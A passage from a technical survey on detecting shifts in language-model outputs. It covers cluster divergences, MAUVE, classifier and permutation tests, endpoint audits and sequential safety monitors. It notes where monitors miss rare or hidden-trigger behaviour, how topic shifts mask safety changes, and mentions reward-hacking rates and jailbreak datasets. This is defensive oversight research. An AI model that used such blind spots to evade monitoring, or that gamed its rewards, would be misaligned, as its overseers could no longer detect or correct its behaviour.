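JS is still better than MMD for rare behaviour, provided the new behaviour gets its own cell. A new cell with share ε contributes (ε/2) ln 2 to JS, so halving the share halves the contribution, whereas squared MMD shrinks with the square of the share.

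### A text monitor from 2023

*Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial system built on this method, which Fiddler AI had run for 18 months. The system works in five steps.

1. Embed a baseline set of texts.
2. Run k-means on the baseline embeddings alone and store the k centres.
3. Record the share of baseline texts in each cell.
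4. Assign every new text to the nearest stored centre, and record the shares for each time window.
5. Report the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the baseline shares and the window's shares.

An ordinary histogram doesn't work here because the number of intervals grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so clusters replace the intervals. Keeping the cluster centres fixed makes one week's measurements comparable with the next week's.

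The drawback is that a new kind of text has no cell of its own, because every cell was drawn around baseline texts. In the worked example, the new outputs would have to join one of the three old cells. If they joined the second, the deployment shares would be (0.35, 0.35, 0.30) and the divergence would fall to 0.0018, a tenth of its former value. If they joined the first, they would exactly replace the outputs that cell had lost, and the divergence would be 0.

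Gupta and colleagues tested the method on human writing: newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews. They artificially changed the mix of categories in the first two and compared later food reviews with those from 2006 and 2007. In tests with ten clusters and 300 dimensions, Word2Vec, an early method that embeds single words, responded poorly throughout. BERT, a language model from 2018, and TF-IDF, which weights words by how distinctive they are, did well on some datasets and badly on others. Google's Universal Sentence Encoder and two OpenAI encoders, Ada-001 and Ada-002, all responded well, and none was consistently best. These encoders are now old, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest.

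Sensitivity stopped improving much beyond six to ten clusters and about 256 dimensions. This may not hold for monitoring in general, because the test shifts were mostly changes in broad subject, such as a sample in which 60% of the posts concerned science. Ten clusters may be too few to isolate a rare behaviour, but adding clusters also adds noise. With k clusters, two samples of n outputs each from an unchanged model differ by roughly (k − 1)/(4n) nats on average. With 5,000 outputs per side, that is about 0.0005 for ten clusters but 0.025 for 500, which is more than the difference the new behaviour produced in the example.

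A design platform used the system to monitor what people typed into its search bar, comparing 1.3 million queries over two and a half months with a baseline of 500,000 earlier ones. The daily divergence rose in the fifth week and stayed high. Most of the rise came from one cluster, which contained gibberish and non-English queries. Engineers then found that a change to the data pipeline that week had affected exactly those queries. Users of the system had asked for this kind of explanation, so Fiddler added sample texts and a list of distinctive words for each cluster.

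### MAUVE

MAUVE, the similarity score that Seegmiller and Preum applied to user prompts, also starts from clusters. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents it as a way to compare model text with human text, but the calculation works for any two samples.

It pools the two samples and clusters them jointly, so a new kind of output can get its own cell. In the main experiments there were 500 cells for 5,000 texts per side. The version they recommend then adds one half to every count, so that no share is exactly zero, and converts the counts into histograms P and Q. Next it forms mixtures of the two,

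R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q,

for values of λ between 0 and 1. For each mixture it computes KL(P‖R_λ) and KL(Q‖R_λ). When λ is near 0 the mixture is almost Q, so the second divergence is close to 0 and the first is at its largest. As λ rises, the first falls and the second grows, and the pairs of values trace a curve. At λ = ½ the average of the pair is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The last step converts each divergence D into exp(−5D), which lies between 0 and 1, and takes the area under the converted curve. Identical histograms give an area of 1, and histograms with no cell in common give almost 0.

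Without the added halves, the area for the four cells in the example is 0.97, about what Seegmiller and Preum got for random sets of prompts. The comparison is rough because the score depends on the number of cells and the sample size, but a new behaviour in one out of twenty replies could easily look like no shift.

Pillutla and colleagues advise against reading much into single values. Adding the halves raised one model's score from 0.589 to 0.655 without changing the ranking of any model. They recommend using the score only to compare systems, over repeated runs, with at least 1,000 texts per side and at least 256 tokens per text. Smaller samples tended to make the two sides look more alike than they were. In the prompt data, Seegmiller and Preum found average scores of 0.61 between groups of users and 0.05 between geographic regions. Their samples were only the minimum recommended size,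 and some prompts were a single short sentence. The finding that regions differ more than user groups is therefore more reliable than either score.

### What the clusters capture

To show that MAUVE measures something people care about, Pillutla and colleagues compared its scores with human ratings of text from eight systems (four sizes of GPT-2, each sampled in two ways). MAUVE's ranking of the systems had a correlation of 0.857 with the ranking by how human-like people found the text. The usual alternative, based on how predictable the text is to another model, had a correlation of 0.810.

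Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, accept that the score works but dispute the reason. In theory, MAUVE compares probabilities of whole texts. The divergence between those probabilities splits into two parts:

KL(texts) = KL(cells) + KL(texts within cells).

Neither part can be negative, and the clustered score includes only the first, so it misses any change within a cell. For example, if one cell held every answer about drug doses, a model could start giving wrong doses without changing the histogram.

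For all four sizes of GPT-2, the probabilities that the clusters implied for the model's texts correlated negatively with the model's own probabilities. Even so, every divergence that Pimentel and colleagues tried agreed better with human ratings when computed from clusters than from short word sequences. Jensen–Shannon divergence did slightly better than MAUVE's area under the curve. The researchers concluded that MAUVE had been "right for the wrong reasons", and that its success came from using clusters.

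They then altered human texts to test what the clusters respond to. They compared 2,500 reference web articles with 2,500 others, changed in one way at a time. Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect, and these ungrammatical texts scored closer to the reference than fluent text from the largest GPT-2. Cutting each article to a third of its length had a larger effect. Swapping the first halves of articles with one another, which destroys coherence, also raised the divergence noticeably. Shuffling all the words, or deleting all common function words, made the texts score as completely different from the reference.

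The texts used to build the clusters also affect which differences they capture. Clusters built from general web pages were fairly good at predicting whether a review was positive or negative, but poor at predicting a text's topic or author. Clusters built from collections with varied topics or authors could predict those too. A monitor should therefore use clusters built from the outputs of the system being monitored, though even these may not separate the behavior of interest.

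In reply, Pillutla and colleagues argue that the embedding is responsible instead. Pimentel and colleagues had compared clustered embeddings with unembedded word sequences, which changed both the embedding and the clustering at once. Pillutla and colleagues kept the embeddings and replaced the clustering with four other estimation methods. With suitable settings, these methods produced rankings that correlated with the original at 0.95 or more. When they replaced the embeddings with two measures of string overlap, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.857 to 0.500 for one measure and 0.286 for the other.

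The first of these experiments is good evidence that clustering isn't essential. The second is weaker than it looks, because the string measures were slow to compute and were run on only 800 and 200 texts instead of 5,000. The highest correlation, 0.928, also came from averaged GloVe word vectors, an older kind of embedding that maps a text and a copy with its words shuffled to the same point. Ranking these eight systems is therefore not a demanding test, since a measure that ignores word order did best at it.

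The two groups agree that the choice of divergence matters little, which is consistent with Franca and Tong's comparison of distances. This favours plain Jensen–Shannon divergence for monitoring, because it is a sum over cells, unlike MAUVE's area.

### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

A researcher can use a classifier to look for differences without choosing cells or a kernel in advance. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) sets out the procedure. The researcher takes equal numbers of reference and deployment outputs, labels them 0 and 1, shuffles them, and splits them into a training set and a held-out set. A classifier learns to predict the labels from the training set, and its accuracy on the held-out set measures the shift. If the output distribution hasn't changed, the labels are arbitrary and accuracy stays near 50%. The held-out set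 is essential because a flexible classifier can memorise its training examples and score well on them even when the labels are arbitrary.

Accuracy has a plain meaning, but it can be as insensitive to a new behaviour as the totals above. The best possible classifier is right with probability

½ + ¼ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

In the four-cell example this comes to 52.5%. The figure is low because the classifier can identify only 5% of deployment outputs with certainty and can do little better than guess on the other 95%, which resemble the reference.

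The classifier's probabilities are more informative than its accuracy. An ideal classifier would give outputs in the first cell a 47% chance of coming from deployment, those in the second and third cells 50%, and those in the fourth 100%. Sorting the held-out outputs by this probability would put the new behaviour at the top of the list. The ratio of the two probabilities for an output also estimates how much more common that output is in one sample than in the other. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses this ratio to build a test that approximates the likelihood-ratio test, the most powerful test when both distributions are known. Accuracy reduces each probability to right or wrong. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives this as one cause of low power, and adds that outputs used for training cannot count towards the result, which matters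 most when data are scarce.

In Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments, a small neural network with 20 hidden units distinguished machine-learning papers about Bayesian methods from papers about deep learning in every run, with 216 held-out examples, whereas the full MMD test succeeded in 91% of runs. On photographs of facial expressions, both methods detected the difference almost every time. A more flexible classifier can find subtler patterns but needs more of the data for training, which leaves fewer examples for the test.

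Strong classifiers have a different drawback when used to measure the size of a shift. Once a classifier separates the two samples perfectly, its accuracy stays at 100% however much further apart they move. Pillutla and colleagues point out that neural networks working on raw pixels have reached perfect accuracy by exploiting small artefacts in generated images. To avoid this, they use a simple linear classifier on frozen embeddings.

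### What the classifier relied on

High accuracy shows that some difference exists, but the classifier will use whichever difference is easiest to detect, which is often length. A change like Anthropic's 100-word cap on Claude Code's final responses would dominate such a test. Suppose that 30% of the reference responses had fewer than 100 words, and that after the cap all responses did. A classifier that labeled every response under 100 words as a deployment response would correctly label 70% of the reference sample and all of the deployment sample. Its accuracy would be 85%, whether or not anything else had changed.

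Layout alone can have a similar effect. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports informal trials with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Deleting four subheadings from a GPT model's translation, without changing the body text, lowered its "AI" score from 50% to 32%. Reordering the paragraphs of another text lowered its score from 89% to 79% in one arrangement and 65% in another. These were a few selected cases, so they don't show how often such effects occur.

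Text stripped of formatting still reflects a model's word habits as well as its conduct. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers to identify which model had written a response. With punctuation, layout marks and extra spaces removed, accuracy on commercial chat models was still 95.1%. Shuffling the words of each response lowered it only to 88.9%, and a simple linear classifier based on word choice reached 85.5%. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other chat models did. A classifier would therefore probably detect a change of model at once from its use of common words, even if the new model behaved the same in every respect that matters for safety. Cluster histograms have nearly the opposite weakness, since deleting every "the" from a text hardly affects them.

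To find out what a classifier used, Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest reading the outputs it labelled with most confidence and examining the weight it gave each feature. The weights are easy to interpret when the features are word counts or length, but a single coordinate of an embedding seldom has a readable meaning. A researcher can also remove a suspected cue and retrain the classifier. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) did this for length in a classifier based on writing style, and length explained little of the result. Dropping the features that measured length directly reduced accuracy from 91.74% to 90.98%. Trimming outputs that had nearly reached the maximum length left it at 91.64%. The paper also divided the texts into four bands by word count and trained a separate classifier in each, because measures such as variety of vocabulary depend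 on length even when length is not a feature.

Such controls can also remove part of what the researcher wants to detect. A shorter answer may have lost a warning or a step of reasoning, and Anthropic's word cap did slightly lower one test score. It is therefore better to report the classifier's accuracy both with and without the control than to assume from the start that length is irrelevant. The subject of the outputs needs the same care, because a classifier can separate the samples when only the prompts have changed.

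## How is a real shift told from chance variation?

A distance between two samples is evidence of a shift only if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. The null hypothesis is that the reference and deployment outputs come from the same distribution. The p-value is the probability of getting a distance at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, but it isn't the probability that the model is unchanged, which also depends on how likely a change was beforehand.

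### The permutation test

If the null hypothesis is true, any other way of assigning the labels "reference" and "deployment" to the outputs was equally likely. A permutation test uses this fact to calculate the p-value from the data themselves.

1. Compute the distance between the two samples.
2. Pool all the outputs and deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the distance between the new groups.
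4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000.
5. Take as the p-value the share of arrangements, including the original one, whose distance is at least as large as the observed distance.

Suppose an encoder reduces each output to a single number. Three reference outputs lie at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three deployment outputs at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so the deployment average is higher by 0.47. There are 20 ways to split six outputs into a reference group and a deployment group of three each, and only the original split gives a difference that large. The p-value is therefore 1/20, or 0.05, the smallest possible with three outputs per side in a one-sided test, which counts only increases. A distance such as MMD ignores direction, so swapping the two groups gives the same value and the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. With ten outputs per side there are 184,756 splits, and this limit is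 too small to matter.

Instead of shuffling, a researcher who can sample freely from the reference model can draw many pairs of samples from it and record the distance between the two samples in each pair. Gao and colleagues did this in their main experiments. When they repeated some of those experiments with permutations, the test detected about as many changes.

The researcher chooses a threshold for the p-value in advance, usually 0.05. At that threshold, 5% of tests give a false alarm when nothing has changed. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a particular real shift at a particular sample size. A test with 30% power misses 70% of such shifts, so a large p-value is evidence of stability only if the power was high.

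### Several answers to one prompt

Shuffling individual outputs is valid only if the outputs are independent, and several answers to one prompt are not. They share a subject and often whole phrases. If each prompt has m answers and the correlation between answers to the same prompt is ρ, then N answers carry as much information about an average as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 100 prompts with ten answers each and a correlation of 0.5, a sample of 1,000 answers is worth about 182.

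If the two samples come from different prompts, the researcher should shuffle whole prompts, keeping all the answers to each prompt together. Shuffling individual answers breaks up the groups of similar answers and makes chance distances look smaller than they are, which leads to false alarms. With three prompts in each sample, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is again 0.05, however many answers each prompt has.

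If both samples use the same prompts, the researcher should shuffle answers only within each prompt. Shuffling across prompts would sometimes put most of the code answers in one group and most of the medical answers in the other. The real samples cannot differ in this way, so the chance distances would be too large and could hide a real shift. The monitor in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shuffles within prompts. It embeds several short answers to each of a fixed set of prompts, computes an energy distance for each prompt and adds the distances up. With three answers per side, each prompt allows 20 arrangements, so two prompts allow 20 × 20 = 400.

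A within-prompt test supports a conclusion only about the prompts it used. To generalise beyond them, a researcher can repeatedly draw whole prompts with replacement and rerun the analysis each time, or run the test on several separate sets of prompts. Gao and colleagues used ten sets.

### The founding study

Most later studies of changes in language-model services compare their methods with the test that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024. They asked each model to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages, and collected replies of up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. The references were five Llama and Mistral models at 32-bit precision. The altered versions stored the weights at 16, 8 or 4 bits, or added a watermark.

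All the kernels the study compared work on strings. The Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two replies have the same token, performed best, with a median power of 77.4% at about ten replies per prompt. The other kernels were one that requires identical replies, one that counts every run of tokens two replies share, and one that converts the number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other into a similarity. The study also tried two classical tests based on counts of identical replies. The Hamming kernel detected 4-bit weights in Llama-3 8B in 93% of tests, compared with 15% for the edit-based kernel. A likely reason is that the edit-based similarity shrinks exponentially with each edit, so almost every pair of long replies scores close to zero.

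The test's power varies widely around the median. The Hamming kernel always detected 8-bit weights in the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models but detected them in only 8% of tests on Llama-3.1 8B, barely above the false alarm rate of about 5%. In an additional model, Gemma-2 9B, it detected even 4-bit weights only 12% of the time. Users therefore can't infer the test's power on the model they rent from its average power.

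The test was also sensitive to light fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples at a low learning rate, and after a single pass of 42 steps the test detected the change more than half the time. It did so even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so training on code had changed the model's wording outside code.

Commercial services return characters instead of tokens, and comparing replies character by character lowered the test's power. For Llama-3 8B, the character-level test detected 8-bit weights 30% of the time with ten replies per prompt and 96% of the time with fifty.

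Gao and colleagues' commercial audit covered 31 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve a model, from nine providers. Meta's weights are commonly used at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, so an endpoint failed only if its outputs differed from both versions at the 1% level in at least half of ten repeated tests. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four run by Perplexity. No test cost more than a dollar. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because under these strict rules the test detected 8-bit weights in Llama-3 8B at most 7% of the time. Liang is also a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and adds that the company did not see the results before publication.

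### Strings or embeddings

The best-known result in this field is therefore about strings, and it doesn't show how well an embedding kernel would have done. Some evidence on embedding kernels comes from *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026), which embeds texts such as oncology notes and film reviews with a small language-model encoder and applies a Gaussian kernel. Its tests detected differences between collections of texts 83% to 90% of the time, with false alarms close to or below the intended rate. However, they did not compare a model's outputs before and after an update. According to the paper, different texts can also receive the same embedding, and then even a characteristic kernel cannot separate them.

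Leshin and colleagues tested an embedding-based monitor on model changes, using 800 requests per check. They replaced the served model with a newer version or one from another family, changed the serving software, or switched to 8-bit weights. The monitor raised an alarm at the first check after each of these changes, but it took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

Neither paper runs the Hamming kernel and an embedding kernel on the same altered models, so it is unclear which is more powerful. They probably suit different kinds of change. Inserting one word at the start of a reply moves every later token to a new position, so the Hamming kernel can score two nearly identical replies as unrelated. An embedding kernel would score them as similar, which makes it useful for detecting changes in meaning, but it could miss the slight changes in wording that lower precision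 produces.

### Significance is not size

A p-value depends on both the size of a shift and the amount of data. Suppose an assistant's refusal rate rises from 5.0% to 5.1%. With a million independent outputs per side, the p-value is about 0.001, although few users would notice the change. If the rate instead rises from 5% to 8%, a test with only 100 outputs per side will usually miss the change.

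In Gao and colleagues' audit, two endpoints serving Llama-3.1 8B had nearly identical test results but very different consequences for users. The test rejected the Fireworks version on programming tasks every time and the Groq version 98% of the time. The Fireworks version had an accuracy of 68%, about the same as Meta's weights at 32-bit precision (67%). The Groq version had an accuracy of 26%, below even the 39% of the 16-bit weights.

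The distance itself, the MMD, is more informative than the p-value, but it only loosely tracks differences in accuracy. Across pairs of endpoints, it accounted for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap. It was sometimes large even when both endpoints failed nearly every task, because they failed in different ways.

A distance is easier to interpret when compared with the distances that known changes produce. On the Wikipedia task, the outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B were 0.03 from those of Meta's weights, about as far as the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. A developer could make a similar scale by measuring how far outputs shift after a harmless rewording of the system prompt and after an unacceptable change.

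### How many outputs a rare behaviour needs

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of outputs, the probability that n independent outputs contain no case of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, a researcher needs this probability to be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, n is about 30,000. By the same calculation, if 30,000 outputs contain no case, the rate could still be as high as about one in 10,000.

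A researcher would need about 176,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of calculator hacking at the rate Williams and colleagues forecast for GPT-5.4, and about 8,500 at the rate they later found. Detecting a change in a rare rate takes more data than seeing a single case. A researcher needs roughly 235,000 outputs in each sample to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

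These figures assume that someone recognises every case and the outputs are independent. If the behaviour appears for only one prompt in 10,000, as it might with a hidden trigger, the test needs 30,000 different prompts. A hundred answers to each of 300 prompts would almost certainly miss it.

### An unchanged model differs from itself

A permutation test assumes that random sampling is the only source of variation under the null hypothesis. But hardware and software also cause the same model to give different answers, even at temperature 0, where it should always choose the most likely token.

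Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two models 20 or 30 times each. At temperature 0, the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs averaged 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, it averaged 0.99 for both. A value of 0.24 means roughly seven distinct answers in 30 runs, so Nicholson's interpretation that about a quarter of runs differ is too loose. Even 30 identical answers would score 0.03. The study is small and measures only wording. It also cannot show which model is inherently more variable, because one ran on a commercial service and the other on Nicholson's own hardware.

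A model can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, mostly because of rounding. On a computer that keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) explains that the order of additions depends on how many requests a server is processing together, so a user's answer can depend on other people's requests. It cites an experiment in which one large Qwen model, given the same input 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different outputs.

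A reference sample collected in one quiet hour may differ from a deployment sample collected in a busy one, even if nobody has changed the model. Spreading the reference sample over different times and machines reduces the problem. Comparing parts of that sample with each other then shows how often the test raises a false alarm. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor reported a change at almost every check of one provider's Kimi K2 endpoint, so a single alarm there meant little. It reported no changes at the endpoint run by the model's developer.

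Honest providers also choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, aims to catch providers that answer some requests with a cheaper model, and it includes these honest choices in its null hypothesis. It simulates 16 to 19 acceptable configurations and sets the alarm threshold so that each triggers it at most 5% of the time. With this threshold and 200 requests, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never detected a provider that substituted 10% of its answers. That version used only two replies per prompt, but a separate check with ten replies per prompt also detected no substitution, even at 25%.

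Much of this failure occurs because squared MMD falls to a hundredth of its full-replacement value when a tenth of the answers come from another model, and some acceptable configurations easily produce a distance that large. *API-TAIL* instead scores each reply separately by how improbable its tokens are under the advertised model. It adjusts for a change of temperature across the whole batch, then counts the replies that remain more than three standard deviations above the expected score. With 200 requests, this method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected the substitution. The method also requires a copy of the advertised model's weights.

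### Cheaper detectors

Testing whole replies every hour is expensive, and several recent methods use far fewer tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They average each token's log probability over repeated requests, take the mean absolute difference between two periods, and apply a permutation test. On 290 versions of five models, altered by fine-tuning, adding noise or deleting weights, the method distinguished altered models from unaltered ones with an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

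The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them. The method also needs token probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large marketplace returned them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, removed that requirement. The team searches for prompts on which the model's two most likely tokens have almost equal probability. At temperature 0, numerical noise makes the model alternate between the two, and a tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, so that one token appears every time. Raising an alarm whenever one of the tokens stops appearing would cause many false alarms with few requests, because if both are equally likely, three requests return the same token 25% of the time, while ten do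 so only 0.2% of the time. The team instead averages the differences over five prompts with three requests each. This reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, compared with 0.88 at $67 for the best setting of Gao and colleagues' test that they tried. For the same number of requests, five prompts sampled ten times worked better than one prompt sampled 50 times. Over 23 days, eight of 53 monitored endpoints changed. The provider's public log confirmed one of these changes, in which it had redirected users of one Mistral model to a different one.

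If the provider shares the random seed it sampled with, a verifier can regenerate a reply almost exactly. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens then match, and that 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly. But for one of the models, a temperature change of 0.1 was hard to distinguish from the differences that arise when honest providers use different graphics processors.

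All of these methods detect a change in the model or its software sooner than a comparison of long replies would. This sensitivity also limits their use in safety work, because a new graphics driver can trigger the same alarm as new weights. Nor does the first token after "x" show whether a model has become more deceptive. The methods are most useful as a low-compute way to decide when to run a fuller comparison.

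### Repeated looks

A team that tests every hour at the 5% level has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in a day, if the tests are independent and nothing has changed. Testing many features at once creates the same problem. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares the distributions of many text features, such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary, and limits false alarms with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For a year of hourly tests, the corrected threshold would be 0.0000057, and a permutation test would need more than 175,000 shuffles to produce a p-value that small.

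A less wasteful approach is to accumulate evidence across tests by betting against the null hypothesis. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each test by a factor that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. If nothing has changed, the probability that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. One detector in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) uses the factor 0.3 × p^(−0.7). A p-value of 0.5 roughly halves the wealth, while a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by about 7.5, so two p-values of 0.01 in a row raise it from 1 to about 57.

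Leshin and colleagues also combine their p-values over time with a method from this family. The guarantee requires the average factor to be at most 1 whatever has happened before, and real monitors may not meet this condition. If a monitor compares every new sample with the same baseline, an unusual baseline lowers all the later p-values together. Leong acknowledges that the guarantee is unproven for a reused reference set, and the same concern applies to Leshin and colleagues' fixed baseline.

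Leong's main detector instead compares a sliding window of the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a frozen set of reference scores. A shorter window responds faster but is noisier. The scores come from four safety classifiers that rate incoming prompts, so the detector picks up what this report calls a prompt shift rather than a change in a model's outputs. It measures the difference between recent and reference scores with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If 90% of the reference scores lie below 0.1 but only 60% of the recent ones do, the gap at 0.1 is 0.3.

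Neighbouring windows share most of their scores, so no simple formula gives the false alarm rate over a whole stream. Leong estimates it by simulation, running the detector on 50 streams without a shift and recording the largest statistic in each. The alarm threshold is the 97th percentile of those 50 maxima. This accounts for the overlap between windows, but the threshold depends on two or three extreme values and holds only for streams of similar length and content.

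The detector raised an alarm in all 800 simulated streams with a shift. Leong counts 694 of these alarms (86.8%) as valid detections. In the other streams, the alarm came before the shift, or the detector also raised one in a matching stream without a shift. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 prompts. The shift was easy to detect because all the prompts before it were harmless, while every prompt after it came from the new source and most were harmful. The false alarm rates of 2% to 9.5% also come from streams that overlapped with those used to set the thresholds.

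About 20% of prompts had to be new for the window of 100 to detect the shift 80% of the time. In the same simulation, CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over a long period, detected the shift after about 930 prompts when only 4% were new. CUSUM's reliability on varied traffic is unclear, because two runs of that experiment gave conflicting false alarm rates.

Ordinary variety among harmless prompts also caused false alarms with the window. When Leong mixed general chat, code, creative writing and long conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. A monitor calibrated only on a less varied test set would therefore probably raise far too many alarms in use.

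Leong also tried MMD on the classifiers' embeddings, and it detected all 120 shifts in the first full window. This speed can't be compared with the delay of 40 prompts, because Leong tested MMD's detection only on windows made up entirely of new prompts. Its false alarm rates ranged from 0% to 10%, based on 30 windows per classifier.

### After the alarm

Because an alarm alone doesn't make the classifier's decisions reliable again, Leong's system tries to do so with conformal prediction, which gives each prompt a set of possible labels that should contain the true one 90% of the time. For each labelled calibration example, the system computes an error, equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. It then finds a cut-off that about 90% of these errors fall below. A new prompt's set contains every label whose error would fall below the cut-off, and the system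 abstains unless the set has exactly one label. The 90% guarantee assumes that the calibration examples resemble the new prompts, and an alarm is a reason to doubt that they do.

To compensate, the system gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. It trains a second classifier to separate old embeddings from new ones and uses that classifier's probabilities to estimate how much more common each example has become. This step failed without warning for three of the four safety classifiers. The second classifier separated old from new perfectly, so every calibration example received the same minimum weight and the cut-off barely moved.

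On paraphrased harmful prompts, the share of prediction sets that contained the true label fell from 0.89 to 0.175 for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and reweighting raised it only to 0.19. Reweighting helped a smaller classifier based on DeBERTa the most, raising the share from 0.395 to 0.785, still below 0.90. One difficulty was that all the calibration examples were harmless and all the new prompts were harmful, so reweighting the examples could not show how the classifier errs on harmful prompts.

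On a collection of real jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety rules, reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before the reweighting raised coverage from 0.555 to 0.885 for Llama Guard 3 and from 0.690 to 0.895 for Google's ShieldGemma. Leong did not test the reduction on the other shifts or measure how often the system abstained. A set that contains both labels always includes the true one, so some of the recovered coverage may have come from abstentions.

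## Did the model change, or did its users ask different things?

A distance can be too large to be due to chance and still reflect only a prompt shift, as with the refusal rates calculated earlier. Suppose an assistant gives unsafe answers to 1% of coding prompts and 5% of medical prompts. If 90% of its prompts are about code and 10% are about medicine, its overall unsafe rate is 1.4%. If the mix moves to 60% code and 40% medicine, the rate rises to 2.6% with no behaviour shift.

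A changing mix can also hide a behaviour shift. Suppose the mix later returns to 90/10, while an update raises the unsafe rates to 2% for code and 8% for medicine. The overall rate is still 2.6% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 8%), even though the assistant has become less safe on both topics.

Embedding distances can be even more misleading. Moving from a 90/10 mix of coding and medical questions to a 60/40 mix in effect replaces 30% of the outputs, all coding answers, with medical ones. The squared MMD between the two periods is then 0.3², or 0.09, times the squared MMD between coding and medical answers. A behaviour shift that made an extra 1.2% of outputs unsafe would contribute 0.012², or 0.000144, times the squared MMD between safe and unsafe answers. If safe and unsafe answers are as far apart as coding and medical ones, the harmless change of topic adds 625 times as much to the squared MMD as the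 change in safety.

Adding the prompts to the comparison doesn't solve the problem. Zhu and Zhao (2026) point out in *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* that an ordinary two-sample test on prompt-answer pairs may report a difference solely because the prompts differ. *Distance and Kernel-Based Measures for Global and Local Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Testing* (2022) calls such tests "generally inapplicable" to this problem. The null hypothesis has to be that each prompt gets the same distribution of answers in training and deployment, regardless of how often the prompt appears in each.

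### Asking the same prompts

The simplest remedy is to send identical prompts to the reference model and the deployed one, which keeps the mix of requests fixed. The auditor has to assume that the prompts resemble real use and that the service handles them like any other prompts. Williams and colleagues replayed the openings of real conversations, which makes the first assumption more plausible. But prompts chosen before release can't include kinds of request that appear only afterwards.

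When each prompt has several answers, the auditor also needs a distance that never compares a coding answer with a medical one. Gao and colleagues use a matched-prompt kernel for this:

k((x, y), (x′, y′)) = 1{x = x′} k̃(y, y′)

The first factor is 1 if the two prompts are identical and 0 otherwise. The second, k̃, can be any kernel on answers, such as their Hamming kernel or a Gaussian kernel on embeddings. The paper equates the resulting squared MMD with the average of the distances for individual prompts, but writing out the sum gives slightly different weights:

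MMD² = Σₓ π(x)² MMD²ₓ,

where MMD²ₓ is the squared MMD between the two sets of answers to prompt x. For m equally common prompts, as in their experiments, this is the average divided by m, and a constant factor makes no difference to a test. With unequal shares the squares do matter. A prompt that makes up 90% of the sample counts 81 times as much as one that makes up 10%.

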